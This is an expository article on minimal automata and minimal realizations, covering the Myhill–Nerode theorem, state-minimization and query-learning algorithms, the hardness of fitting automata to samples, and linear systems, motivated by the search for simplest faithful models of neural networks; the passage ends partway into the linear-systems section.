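# Minimal automata, minimal realizations and the search for simplest faithful models of neural networks

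## What it means for a model to be minimal, faithful and canonical

A minimal model of a system is a smallest machine with the same external behaviour. The idea comes from automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move between internal states as they read inputs, and from control theory, the engineering study of systems that respond to inputs over time. The classical Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, shows that every behaviour of a finite automaton has one smallest deterministic machine, and a classical theorem by Rudolf Kalman, from the early 1960s, does the same for linear systems. Researchers now look for minimal models of artificial neural networks, whose outputs are easy to record but whose inner workings are hard to describe.

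### Behaviour and realization

Suppose a desk lamp has one button. The lamp is off at first, and each press toggles it. Someone who can only press the button and look at the lamp will find that it is on exactly when the number of presses so far is odd. That rule is the lamp's *behaviour*, the map from input histories to outputs.

Two factories could build this lamp differently. One uses a two-position latch that flips with each press. The other uses a four-position rotary switch that moves with each press through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and the bulb lights in positions 1 and 3. The two lamps respond identically to every sequence of presses.

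The position of the latch or the switch is the machine's *state*: what it keeps of the past in order to determine its future outputs. In symbols, a deterministic machine has a set $S$ of states, a starting state $s_0$, an update rule $\delta$ that takes a state and an input to the next state, and an output rule $\lambda$ that gives each state an output. Write $\delta(s,w)$ for the state that the machine reaches from $s$ after a whole sequence of inputs $w$. The behaviour of the machine is then the function

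$$f(w) = \lambda(\delta(s_0, w)),$$

and any machine that produces a given $f$ is a *realization* of $f$. For the latch, $S = \{0,1\}$ and a press adds 1 modulo 2. For the switch, $S = \{0,1,2,3\}$ and a press adds 1 modulo 4. Both have the output "on" in odd-numbered states.

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) proposed the word "realization" for a linear system that reproduces a given response. Kalman remarked that calculating the response from the equations is trivial, but finding equations from the response is not, and an engineer who finds equations that fit still has to ask which of possibly very many realizations is the actual system. He also described state, informally, as the least information about the past that suffices to predict its effect on the future. The rotary switch stores more than that, because it distinguishes zero presses from two even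 though the difference never affects what the lamp does later. It is cleaner to use "state" for whatever the machine stores and to treat minimality as a separate property.

A *faithful model* of a behaviour is a machine that reproduces it exactly. If approximation is allowed, the model's error must stay within a limit, and both the limit and the way of measuring the error must be specified.

### Merging states

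How does one get from the switch to the latch? The tool is an *equivalence relation*, a way of sorting the members of a set into classes that do not overlap. (Formally, everything is related to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if $r$ is related to $s$ and $s$ to $t$, then $r$ is related to $t$.) The relation that matters here is

$$s \sim t \quad\text{when}\quad \lambda(\delta(s,w)) = \lambda(\delta(t,w)) \text{ for every input sequence } w,$$

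the empty sequence included. In words, no experiment that starts in $s$ gives a different result from the same experiment started in $t$. Edward Moore studied such experiments in 1956 to find out what an observer can conclude about the inside of a machine without opening it, and Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, built a theory of minimal machines on them alone.

In the rotary switch, position 0 is equivalent to position 2, and 1 to 3. Merging equivalent states gives a smaller machine, the *quotient*. Its states are the classes $[s]$, its update rule takes $[s]$ and an input $u$ to $[\delta(s,u)]$, and its output in $[s]$ is $\lambda(s)$. The update rule is well defined because equivalent states move to equivalent states. If some sequence $w$ distinguished their successors after the input $u$, then $u$ followed by $w$ would distinguish the original states.

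The quotient of the switch has two states, $\{0,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, which each press exchanges. That is the latch with longer names. Two machines that differ only in this way are *isomorphic*: there is a one-to-one pairing $h$ of all the states of one with all the states of the other, such that

$$h(s_0) = s_0', \qquad h(\delta(s,u)) = \delta'(h(s),u), \qquad \lambda(s) = \lambda'(h(s)).$$

For linear systems, whose states are vectors, an isomorphism is a change of coordinates $\bar{x} = Tx$ with an invertible matrix $T$. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization*, use *morphism* for a map that respects updates and outputs in this sense, whether or not it has an inverse. The map that sends each switch position to its remainder on division by 2 is a morphism onto the latch, but it is not an isomorphism because two switch positions map to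 each latch position.

Merging equivalent states can leave behind states that no input leads to. Suppose a manufacturer adds to the latch a test position that makes the bulb flash but that no sequence of presses can reach. No other position is equivalent to it, so merging never removes it, but it has no effect on the latch's behaviour. A machine is *reachable* when inputs can lead to every state (in the linear case, when the states they lead to span the whole state space), and *observable* when any two of its states differ in some future output. Grigoryeva and Ortega describe a canonical realization as what remains after dropping the unused states and merging the indistinguishable ones. Their interest was practical because the recurrent neural networks they work on carry a state from one time step to the next, and in some applications that state has thousands of components.

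### Three claims inside "the simplest model"

The phrase "the simplest model of this behaviour" combines three claims. The first is *existence*, which means that some faithful model has the fewest states. This is nearly trivial, because if any finite faithful model exists, there is a smallest number of states that suffices. The second is *uniqueness*, which means that all faithful models with the fewest states are isomorphic, and this justifies the word "the". The third and strongest is *universality*, which means that a morphism maps every faithful model in the class onto the smallest one, so the smallest model is a coarse description of all the others.

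A behaviour can have a smallest machine without that machine being unique. A nondeterministic automaton may have several starting states and several arrows with the same label leaving one state. It accepts a string if at least one path that spells the string leads from a starting state to an accepting state. *Nondeterministic Automata and JSL-dfas* (Myers, 2020) lists accepting only the strings *a* and *aa* as a behaviour with five different smallest machines. One can find all five by hand.

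The path for *aa* must visit three different states, because a repeated state would create a loop and the machine would accept longer strings too. We can call these states 1, 2 and 3, with arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, a start at 1 and acceptance at 3. This machine accepts only *aa*. To add the string *a*, a designer can make state 2 accepting, make state 2 a second starting state, or draw a shortcut arrow from 1 to 3. The designer can also combine the shortcut with either of the other two changes, but cannot make state 2 both starting and accepting, because the machine would then accept the empty string. That leaves five machines. All are faithful and have the minimum three states, and no renaming of states turns one into another.

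Universality also fails here, because it implies uniqueness, at least where size means a finite number of states. Suppose every faithful deterministic machine mapped onto some smallest machine $M$. Any other such machine with the same finite number of states would map onto $M$ too. A map from $n$ states onto $n$ states must be one to one, so the two machines would be isomorphic.

The converse does not hold. The latch is the only smallest deterministic machine for the lamp, up to isomorphism, but the version with the flashing test position does not map onto it, because no latch position flashes. For this reason, theorems of this kind either cover only reachable machines or make a slightly weaker claim. *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) makes the weaker claim that the minimal automaton "divides" every other automaton for the same language, meaning that it is a quotient of some part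 of that automaton. Grigoryeva and Ortega restrict the claim to reachable machines. They prove that, for systems in which each input sequence determines the output, there is exactly one morphism from a reachable realization to an observable realization of the same behaviour.

Two equivalent machines that are not minimal may have no map between them that respects both the updates and the outputs. Calude and colleagues give an example with two ten-state machines. For every state of either machine, some state of the other gives the same outputs under all inputs, yet no such map exists in either direction. Merging the equivalent states of each machine produces isomorphic quotients.

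Authors use different terms and definitions. Kalman's "irreducible" realization has the fewest dimensions. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies machines that take actions and emit random outputs. It calls such a machine minimal if its states cannot be merged any further, though another machine with the same behaviour may have fewer states. Below, *minimal* means smallest, and a *canonical minimal model* is a smallest faithful model that is unique up to isomorphism within a stated class of machines.

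### Smallest in which class, and by what measure

The qualification "within a stated class" carries a lot of weight. Of the five machines for *a* and *aa*, only one is deterministic, with a single start and at most one arrow per letter out of each state: the machine that makes state 2 accepting. Forbid guessing and uniqueness returns. (Some textbooks also require an arrow for every letter out of every state. The machine then needs a fourth state, a dead end for strings that are already too long, so even the count depends on a convention.)

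Forbidding guesses can make the smallest machine exponentially larger. Myers considers strings of *a*'s and *b*'s in which the $(n+1)$th letter from the end is an *a*. A nondeterministic machine needs $n+2$ states, since it can guess which *a* is the right one and count the letters that follow. A deterministic machine has to keep track of the last $n+1$ letters, which takes $2^{n+1}$ states. For the tenth letter from the end, that is 11 states against 1,024. The smallest nondeterministic machine is not unique, though. It has $2n+3$ optional arrows, so there are $2^{2n+3}$ smallest versions, over two million in this case. Some classes of machine fall between these two. *Residual* automata, for example, may guess, but the strings accepted from each state must be exactly those that can complete some particular beginning. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) reports that each language has a unique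 smallest machine of this kind.

Which machine is minimal also depends on what one counts. If one counts arrows instead of states, only two of the five machines for *a* and *aa* remain, the ones without the shortcut, and they are mirror images of each other. For machines with random outputs, one might instead measure the entropy of the state, which is the average number of bits needed to store it. A machine with many states can have low entropy if it spends nearly all its time in a few of them, and Rosas and colleagues note that the model with the fewest states need not have the least entropy. For neural networks, the natural count is often the number of weights, which can be far smaller than the number of states. About 400 weights can describe the connections among 20 on-off units that have over a million joint states.

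Where states are vectors of real numbers, size usually means dimension, and dimension has a trap in it. Without some restriction on the update rules it measures nothing, because one can interleave the digits of two real numbers and store both as one. So the class needs structure, such as linear or polynomial rules. Sontag (2026), in *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs*, a revision of a thesis he wrote under Kalman fifty years earlier, takes the polynomial case and gives this example, in which $u$ is the input and $y$ the output:

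$$x(t+1) = u(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t)^2.$$

One dimension is the least possible, since the output depends on the previous input, but the states $a$ and $-a$ are indistinguishable. Storing $z = x^2$ instead gives the system $z(t+1) = u(t)^2$, $y(t) = z(t)$, which also has dimension one but lacks this redundancy. The two systems are not isomorphic, even though squaring maps the first to the second. The argument from counting states does not work here, because a polynomial map can merge points without lowering the dimension. Sontag calls a realization canonical when it is observable and, up to a limiting process, reachable, with both notions adapted to polynomials. The aim is a machine that depends only on what the behaviour implies. A linear realization is canonical exactly when it has the least dimension. Every canonical polynomial realization also has the least dimension, but a polynomial realization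 of least dimension need not be canonical, as the first system shows.

Merging states can even lead out of the class altogether. Another of Sontag's systems has two state variables, here $p$ and $q$, and rules that amount to

$$p(t+1) = p(t)+u(t), \qquad q(t+1) = (p(t)+1)(q(t)+1)-1, \qquad y(t)=q(t).$$

Once $q$ equals $-1$ it stays there, so all the states on the line $q = -1$ are equivalent. Collapsing that line to a point produces a system that is no longer polynomial. Sontag proves that no observable polynomial system has this behaviour, and he had to enlarge the class of systems to recover canonical realizations.

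The relation $\sim$ also reflects a choice to let the experimenter try every input sequence. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) instead allows only a fixed family of finite-state experimenters and merges the histories that none of them can tell apart. The quotient is again minimal and unique, but only relative to that family.

### What a system must represent

Uniqueness matters to researchers who study agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting on an environment, because a unique smallest model would settle what an agent has to represent. If every faithful model in a class maps onto one smallest model, then any agent that contains a faithful model from that class has internal states that draw at least the distinctions of the smallest one, however it was built or trained, and an investigator knows what to look for. If there are several smallest models,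 finding one of them in one agent settles little about the next agent. This argument assumes that the agent contains a model at all, and the evidence for that used to be thin. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's well-known 1970 theorem is supposed to show that every good regulator of a system is a model of that system, but *General agents contain world models* (2025) objects that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must act deterministically. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) notes that the classical results show that optimal control can use a world model, not that it must, and proves theorems under which good average performance does require one.

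Which classes of machine have a canonical minimal model, and why? Does one still exist when the machine is nondeterministic or its behaviour is random, and does it matter whether the model must predict random behaviour or only generate it? If small errors are allowed, is there still a unique smallest model, and can it be computed? A neural network is given as a list of weights, and a recurrent network also passes through states. Is there a canonical minimal model for the weights or for the states, and do trained networks contain it?

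## The smallest deterministic automaton for a language

Deterministic finite automata are the classic example of machines with a canonical minimal model. Such an automaton has finitely many states, and each state has exactly one outgoing arrow for each letter. It reads a string letter by letter and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. The strings it accepts form its *language*, which is the automaton's behaviour here. The theorem of John Myhill and Anil Nerode shows how to construct the smallest automaton from the language alone.

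### Beginnings that no continuation separates

Take a language $L$ and two strings $x$ and $y$, and think of them as beginnings of longer strings. A continuation $z$ *separates* them if exactly one of $xz$ and $yz$ belongs to $L$. The Myhill–Nerode relation counts two beginnings as equivalent when no continuation separates them:

$$x \equiv_L y \quad\text{when}\quad xz \in L \iff yz \in L \ \text{ for every string } z.$$

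This is the relation $\sim$ of the previous section, moved from states to strings.

Let $L$ be the set of strings over the letters *a* and *b* that end in *ab*. If $x$ ends in *a*, then $xz$ is in $L$ exactly when $z$ is *b* or ends in *ab*, so all strings that end in *a* are equivalent. If $x$ ends in *ab*, then $xz$ is in $L$ exactly when $z$ is empty or ends in *ab*, so these strings form a second class. For every other string $x$ (the empty string $\varepsilon$, the string *b*, and all strings that end in *bb*), $xz$ is in $L$ exactly when $z$ ends in *ab*, so these form a third class. The three classes are distinct because the continuation *b* separates *a* from $\varepsilon$, and the empty continuation separates *ab* from both.

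The *Hankel matrix* of $L$ is an infinite table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. An entry is 1 if the two together make a string in $L$, and 0 otherwise. Two beginnings are equivalent when their rows are the same, so the table has infinitely many rows but only three different ones. Some recent tests of language models build on this comparison of rows.

### The theorem and its proof

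The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a finite automaton for $L$ exists exactly when $\equiv_L$ has finitely many classes. The smallest automaton then has one state per class, and it is unique up to isomorphism.

*The classes form an automaton.* Let $[x]$ be the class of $x$. The automaton starts in $[\varepsilon]$, moves from $[x]$ to $[xc]$ on reading the letter $c$, and accepts in $[x]$ if $x$ is in $L$. These rules use a particular member $x$ of the class, so we must check that any other member $y$ gives the same result. The next class is the same, as with the quotient, because if $z$ separated $xc$ from $yc$, then $cz$ would separate $x$ from $y$. Also, $x$ and $y$ are either both in $L$ or both outside it, because otherwise the empty continuation would separate them. After reading $x$ the automaton is in $[x]$, so it accepts exactly the strings in $L$.

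*No automaton for $L$ has fewer states.* Suppose that $x$ and $y$ lead some automaton for $L$ from its start to the same state. Then, for every $z$, $xz$ and $yz$ also lead to the same state, so the automaton accepts both or neither. Hence $x \equiv_L y$. Beginnings from different classes therefore lead to different states, so the automaton has at least as many states as there are classes.

*Any automaton of that size is isomorphic to the class automaton.* Suppose an automaton for $L$ has exactly as many states as there are classes. By the second step, each class leads to at least one state of its own, so here each class leads to exactly one state and no states are left over. Let $h(q)$ be the class whose beginnings lead to state $q$. Then $h$ pairs states with classes one to one. If $x$ leads to $q$, then $xc$ leads to $\delta(q,c)$, so $h(\delta(q,c)) = [xc]$, which is also where the class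 automaton goes from $[x]$ on reading $c$. The starting states and accepting states match too.

The second step is also a practical way to prove lower bounds on the number of states. No finite automaton recognizes the language of strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, because the continuation $b^i$ separates $a^i$ from every other $a^j$ when $i$ is at least 1. The University of Chicago's *The minimal DFA* applies the argument to strings in which the number of *a*'s is a multiple of $m$ and the number of *b*'s is a multiple of $n$. The obvious automaton tracks the two counts modulo $m$ and $n$, which takes $mn$ states. The $mn$ beginnings $a^i b^j$ with $i<m$ and $j<n$ are pairwise separable, so no deterministic automaton for this language has fewer states.

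MacIver, in *The Myhill–Nerode theorem and the Minimal Deterministic Automaton*, carries out the third step without counting states, showing that the same map $h$ takes every reachable automaton for $L$ onto the class automaton, even if both are infinite. This is the universality property of the previous section. Equivalently, as D'Souza (2018) describes it in *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*, every reachable automaton for $L$ is the class automaton with some of its states split into copies.

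The proof uses determinism only once, to show that two beginnings which lead to the same state have the same future. In a nondeterministic automaton, a beginning may lead to several states at once, so two beginnings can share one state and still have different futures because of the others. This is why there can be five smallest machines for *a* and *aa* without contradicting the theorem. A more general version of the proof, which factors the map from pasts to futures, also covers linear systems.

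### Shrinking an automaton

A programmer who wants to recognize strings that end in *ab* might simply store the last two letters. That takes five states:

| State | String so far | Next state after *a* | Next state after *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | empty | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | ends in *aa* | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | is *a*, or ends in *ba* | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (accepting) | ends in *ab* | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | is *b*, or ends in *bb* | 2 | 4 |

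All five states are reachable, so reducing the automaton to three states requires merging equivalent ones. Equivalence can't be checked directly from its definition, which refers to infinitely many strings. Moore's 1956 method avoids this problem by starting with the coarsest possible grouping of states and splitting groups only when necessary.

At first there are two blocks, the accepting state $\{3\}$ and the rejecting states $\{0,1,2,4\}$. In each round, a block splits if some letter sends its members to different blocks. The letter *a* sends all of 0, 1, 2 and 4 to rejecting states. The letter *b* sends 1 and 2 to the accepting state but 0 and 4 to a rejecting one, so after one round the blocks are $\{3\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{0,4\}$. In the next round, each letter sends 1 and 2 to the same block, and likewise 0 and 4. Nothing splits, so the method stops with the three classes found above.

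After $h$ rounds, two states share a block exactly when no string of at most $h$ letters separates them. This follows by induction, because a string of $h+1$ letters is one letter followed by $h$ more. If a round changes nothing, later rounds start from the same blocks and change nothing either, so it is safe to stop, and no string of any length separates two states that still share a block.

Merging states with identical rows in the table, such as 1 and 2 or 0 and 4 in this example, does not always produce the smallest automaton. *Minimization of Automata* gives a counterexample with two accepting states and a single letter that switches between them. The automaton accepts every string, so one state would be enough, but the two rows differ, so the states are not merged. Moore's method starts with both states in one block and never splits it, which leaves one state.

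An automaton with $n$ states allows at most $n-2$ splitting rounds, since there are two blocks at the start and never more than $n$. Each round takes time proportional to $n$ for a fixed alphabet, so the worst case is quadratic. An automaton that accepts all strings of at least a given length over one letter reaches this worst case, because each round splits off a single state. But Bassino, David and Nicaud (2009) proved in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* that the average time over random reachable automata is at most of order $n \log n$, and David later proved an upper bound of order $n \log\log n$ on the average for random automata with no condition on reachability.

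Hopcroft's *An n log n Algorithm for Minimizing States in a Finite Automaton* (1971) reduced the worst case from $n^2$ to $n \log n$. For a million states, $n^2$ is a trillion and $n\log_2 n$ is about twenty million. The method keeps a list of *splitters*, each consisting of a block $P$ and a letter $c$. Using a splitter divides every block into the states that $c$ sends into $P$ and the states that it sends elsewhere. If the method has already used $P$ with $c$, and $P$ later breaks into $P'$ and $P''$, then $c$ sends either all the states in any current block into $P$ or none of them. Dividing by $P'$ therefore has the same effect as dividing by $P''$, so the method needs only one of them and uses the smaller. Each time a state turns up again in a splitter with the same letter, the splitter is at most half its former size, so this can happen only about $\log_2 n$ times.

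In the five-state machine, the smaller starting block is $\{3\}$. No state goes to 3 under *a*, but states 1 and 2 go there under *b*, which splits $\{0,1,2,4\}$ into $\{1,2\}$ and $\{0,4\}$. The algorithm adds one of these two blocks, say $\{1,2\}$, to the list. Every state goes into $\{1,2\}$ under *a* and none does under *b*, so no block splits further and the list is empty.

Janusz Brzozowski's method produces the minimal automaton by reversing an automaton and making it deterministic, then doing both again. Reversing it means turning all its arrows around and exchanging its starting and accepting states. The result is usually nondeterministic, so the method uses the *subset construction* to build a deterministic automaton whose states are the sets of old states the reversed automaton could be in, keeping only the sets that some string reaches.

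The reversal of the five-state machine accepts the strings that begin with *ba*. It starts in $\{3\}$. The letter *b* leads to $\{1,2\}$, and then *a* leads to $\{0,1,2,3,4\}$, where it stays whatever letters follow. Any other beginning leads to the empty set, a dead end. Reversing this four-state automaton and applying the subset construction again gives three states with the same arrows as the class automaton of $L$.

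This works because reversing a reachable deterministic automaton $D$ and then applying the subset construction already gives a minimal automaton for the mirror-image language. Each state of the new automaton is a set of states of $D$. If two of these sets, $X$ and $Y$, differ, then some state $q$ of $D$ is in one of them, say $X$, but not in the other. Some string $u$ leads $D$ from its start state to $q$ and, because $D$ is deterministic, to no other state. Reading $u$ backwards from $X$ therefore leads to a set that contains the start state of $D$ and so is accepting, but reading it backwards from $Y$ does not, so $X$ and $Y$ cannot be merged. By the same argument, repeating both steps on the new automaton gives a minimal automaton for the original language.

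The subset construction can greatly increase the number of states. A deterministic automaton needs only twelve states to check that the tenth letter of a string is an *a*, but for the reversed language, where the tenth letter from the end is an *a*, it needs 1,024, as in the earlier example. *Theory of Atomata* (2011) nevertheless reports that double reversal performs well in practice, often better than Hopcroft's method. Double reversal also accepts a nondeterministic automaton as input, which the splitting methods do not.

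### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The algorithms of Moore, Hopcroft and Brzozowski all require the update table. If the automaton's inner workings are hidden, an investigator can only choose strings and record whether it accepts them. Testing one string in this way is called a *membership query*. As lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out, no finite number of membership queries can identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages (the languages of finite automata) fit any finite set of answers.

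Knowing that the automaton has at most $n$ states makes it possible to identify its language by testing strings, but the number of tests can grow exponentially with $n$. Suppose two $n$-state automata accept different languages. If we run Moore's method on all $2n$ states together, the two starting states end up in different blocks after at most $2n-2$ rounds, so some string of at most $2n-2$ letters separates the automata. Testing all strings up to that length is therefore conclusive, but for twenty states and two letters, there are about 550 billion of them. No testing strategy can always avoid an exponential search. For example, a "combination lock" automaton over two letters accepts only one string of $n$ letters. It has $n+2$ states, but finding the accepted string can take $2^n$ tries.

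Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, added a second kind of question, the *equivalence query*. The learner proposes an automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a string on which the proposal and the target differ. With both kinds of query, Angluin's algorithm L* finds the minimal automaton in polynomial time.

The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* presents a streamlined version. The learner keeps a list of *access words*, which stand for the states found so far, and a list of *test words*, which are continuations that separate them. No two access words may have the same results on all the tests. Before proposing an automaton, the learner checks each access word followed by any one letter. If the results of such an extension match those of no access word,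 the extension becomes an access word. Once every extension matches an access word, these matches determine the arrows of the proposed automaton.

Suppose the target is again the language of strings that end in *ab*. The learner starts with $\varepsilon$ as the only access word and the only test. The strings $\varepsilon$, *a* and *b* are all outside the language, so this test does not distinguish them, and the learner proposes a one-state automaton that rejects every string. The teacher replies with the counterexample *ab*.

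The learner now looks for the place where the proposal goes wrong. In the proposal, reading *a* leads back to the state $\varepsilon$, so *a* and $\varepsilon$ should have the same future. But *a* followed by *b* is in the language, and $\varepsilon$ followed by *b* is not. So *a* becomes an access word and *b* a test. Next the learner checks the extensions. The string *b* behaves like $\varepsilon$ and *aa* behaves like *a*, but *ab* has new results, so it also becomes an access word:

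| Access word | In the language? | In the language after adding *b*? |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | no | no |
| *a* | no | yes |
| *ab* | yes | no |

The extension *aba* matches *a*, and *abb* matches $\varepsilon$. The learner proposes an automaton with these three states, and the teacher confirms it. The run takes two equivalence queries and membership queries about eleven different strings. The table is a small part of the Hankel matrix, just large enough to show all its different rows.

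The argument that no automaton has fewer states than there are classes also shows why L* stops. Test words separate all the access words, so the number of access words never exceeds the $m$ states of the minimal automaton. Every counterexample yields at least one new access word, so the learner needs at most $m$ equivalence queries. A binary search finds the faulty step in a counterexample of length $\ell$ with about $\log_2 \ell$ membership queries, and filling the table takes at most $m^2(1+k)$ more for an alphabet of $k$ letters. Instead of searching, Angluin's original version adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table. It must then also check that words with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is appended to each.

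The weak point is the need for a teacher who can answer equivalence queries. Someone who already had the target automaton could do this easily, but they would have no need to learn it. With a real black box, the learner has to test many strings instead, and a proposed automaton that passes every test may still be wrong. For example, if the black box accepts only one string, as a combination lock does, tests can't distinguish it from an automaton that rejects everything until they include that string.

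### Fitting an automaton to a fixed sample

Often the learner cannot ask questions and has only a finite sample of strings, each labeled "accept" or "reject". The natural goal is then to find the smallest automaton that agrees with the sample, but there may be more than one. If the sample contains only $\varepsilon$, labeled "reject", and *a*, labeled "accept", the smallest automata that agree with it have two states. The arrow for *a* from the start state must lead to the accepting state, but over the alphabet of *a* and *b* the other three arrows can each lead to either state. This gives eight smallest automata, each the canonical minimal model of a different language.

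Finding even one of them is NP-hard, as Gold (1978) proved in *Complexity of automaton identification from given data*. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore exist unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Gold's machines put their outputs on the arrows rather than the states, so his proof has to be adapted for ordinary automata. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found that two published adaptations to ordinary automata over two letters were wrong, and supplied a correct one.

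Minimizing a given automaton is easy, but finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample of accepted and rejected strings is hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows why with a proof adapted from earlier work by Zhang. The proof takes a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, and uses every point and every line as a letter. The sample labels $\varepsilon$ as accepted and each string that consists of a single point as rejected. For each line $e$ between points $v$ and $w$, it labels $ve$ as accepted and $we$ as rejected. The continuation $e$ therefore separates $v$ from $w$, so the two points must lead to different rejecting states. Points with no line between them may share a state. An automaton with $K+1$ states fits the sample exactly when the points can be coloured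 with $K$ colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and graph colouring is a well-known NP-complete problem.

The sample is a Hankel matrix with most of its entries missing. In the full matrix, having the same row is an equivalence relation, so the matrix determines which strings belong together. With entries missing, being indistinguishable in the sample is no longer an equivalence relation, because $u$ may be indistinguishable from $v$, and $v$ from $w$, even though the sample distinguishes $u$ from $w$. The learner therefore has to choose which strings to group together, and there can be exponentially many ways to choose.

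Finding an automaton that is only approximately minimal is also hard. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with fewer than $\mathit{opt}^k$ states for any constant $k$, where $\mathit{opt}$ is the smallest possible number. This holds even for a two-letter alphabet, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) shows that, for a sample of size $N$, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of $N^{1-\epsilon}$ of the optimum for any $\epsilon > 0$. A factor of order $N$ is easy to achieve by giving each prefix that occurs in the sample its own state.

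If the sample includes all strings up to some length, an algorithm of Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin finds a smallest consistent automaton in time polynomial in the size of the sample, although that size is exponential in the length. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of those strings is missing. Dumitru and colleagues consider a case closer to ordinary monitoring, in which an observer sees a machine's binary input and output at every step of one long run. Finding the smallest machine that fits these observations is still NP-hard.

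These theorems are about finding small automata, so they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could predict well using a very large automaton or something other than an automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to rule out much of this possibility. They showed that if certain problems, such as factoring large numbers of a special form, are intractable, then no efficient algorithm can learn to predict every finite automaton from random examples.

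### Random automata

Worst cases of this kind are deliberate constructions, but *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns almost all random automata. Each automaton has $n$ states and two letters, and each of its $2n$ arrows leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. The learner sees independent, uniformly random words of one fixed length $m$, each labeled by whether the automaton accepts it, but does not see the states along the way.

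For every $\beta > 0$, a version of the algorithm works for all update tables outside a set of probability $o(n^{-\beta})$, with any starting state and any accepting set. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, it returns a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new random words of the same length $m$. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in $n$, $m$, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(2/\gamma)$, with a degree that depends only on $\beta$. Exhaustive search would go through $n^{2n}2^n$ candidates.

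L* recognizes a state by trying several continuations from it, and here the learner cannot do that, because every word shows the result of only one continuation from a hidden state. Cheng recovers the missing comparison statistically. Choose a short history and two tests, and code the labels as $+1$ and $-1$. Find the average label of the words that end in the history followed by one test, do the same for the other test, and multiply the two averages. The product describes two independent runs that read the same history and then different tests. By the end of the history some pairs of runs have met in the same state, while others are still apart. Let $J_l$ be the average of this product over all histories of length $l$. When the histories grow by one letter, the share of pairs still apart shrinks by a nearly constant factor $x$, and the learner can estimate $x$ from the labels. In the combination

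$$\frac{J_{l+1} - x J_l}{1-x}$$

the pairs that are still apart nearly cancel. What remains is the average product of the two tests applied to one and the same state. From many such products the learner works out which classes of states the automaton keeps returning to, where "class" has the Myhill–Nerode sense, and how the letters move between them. Tables in which a run can get stuck in a small group of states need a separate treatment.

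The result is far from practical. In a simpler baseline version, with words of length $n$ and random accepting states, the number of examples in the first batch alone grows like $n^{573{,}722}$, up to logarithmic factors. Cheng also tested the decoding step on 61 random automata with 6, 10 or 16 states, using exact averages instead of estimates. With histories of 20 letters or more, it recovered 58 of them. In each of the other three, some pairs of states have no word that takes both to the same state.

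Cheng's theorem guarantees accurate prediction on random words of a single length, which is a weaker result than recovering the minimal automaton. When the target is a designed automaton, another automaton can predict accurately and still differ greatly from the minimal one. For example, the minimal automaton for a combination lock with a twenty-letter combination has 22 states, but the one-state automaton that rejects everything is wrong on only one of the roughly one million words of that length.

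## The smallest linear system for a given response

The state of a linear system is a vector of $n$ real numbers. There are infinitely many such vectors, so we measure the size of the system by the dimension $n$ instead of the number of states. The Hankel matrix still determines the smallest possible size, but this is now the matrix's *rank* instead of its number of different rows. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others.

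### The response to a single pulse

A discrete-time linear system with one input $u$ and one output $y$ follows the rules

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t),$$

where $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, $B$ is a column of $n$ numbers and $C$ is a row of $n$ numbers. (Many authors add a term $Du(t)$ to the output. It passes the input straight through without storing anything, so it has no effect on the size of the state.) Suppose the system starts at rest, with $x(0)=0$, and receives a single pulse, $u(0)=1$, followed by zeros. Its state is then $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on, and its outputs from time 1 onwards are

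$$h_k = CA^kB, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

This sequence is the *impulse response*. Any input is a sum of scaled and delayed pulses, so if the system starts at rest, its output is the corresponding sum of scaled and delayed copies of the impulse response. The impulse response therefore determines the output of such a system for every input.

Suppose an engineer sends a pulse into a linear system and records the outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. A one-dimensional system cannot produce this sequence, because $A$ would be a single number and each output would be the same multiple of the one before. How many dimensions does the system need?

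### Reachable and observable systems

The states that inputs can lead to from rest are the weighted sums of $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on. One can stop at $A^{n-1}B$, since $A^n$ is a weighted sum of lower powers of $A$ (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). For observability, compare two states under the same inputs. The inputs contribute equally to both outputs, so the outputs differ only through $Cx, CAx, CA^2x, \ldots$, where $x$ is the difference of the two states. Both properties thus become conditions on the rank of a matrix:

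$$\mathcal{R} = \begin{pmatrix} B & AB & \cdots & A^{n-1}B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

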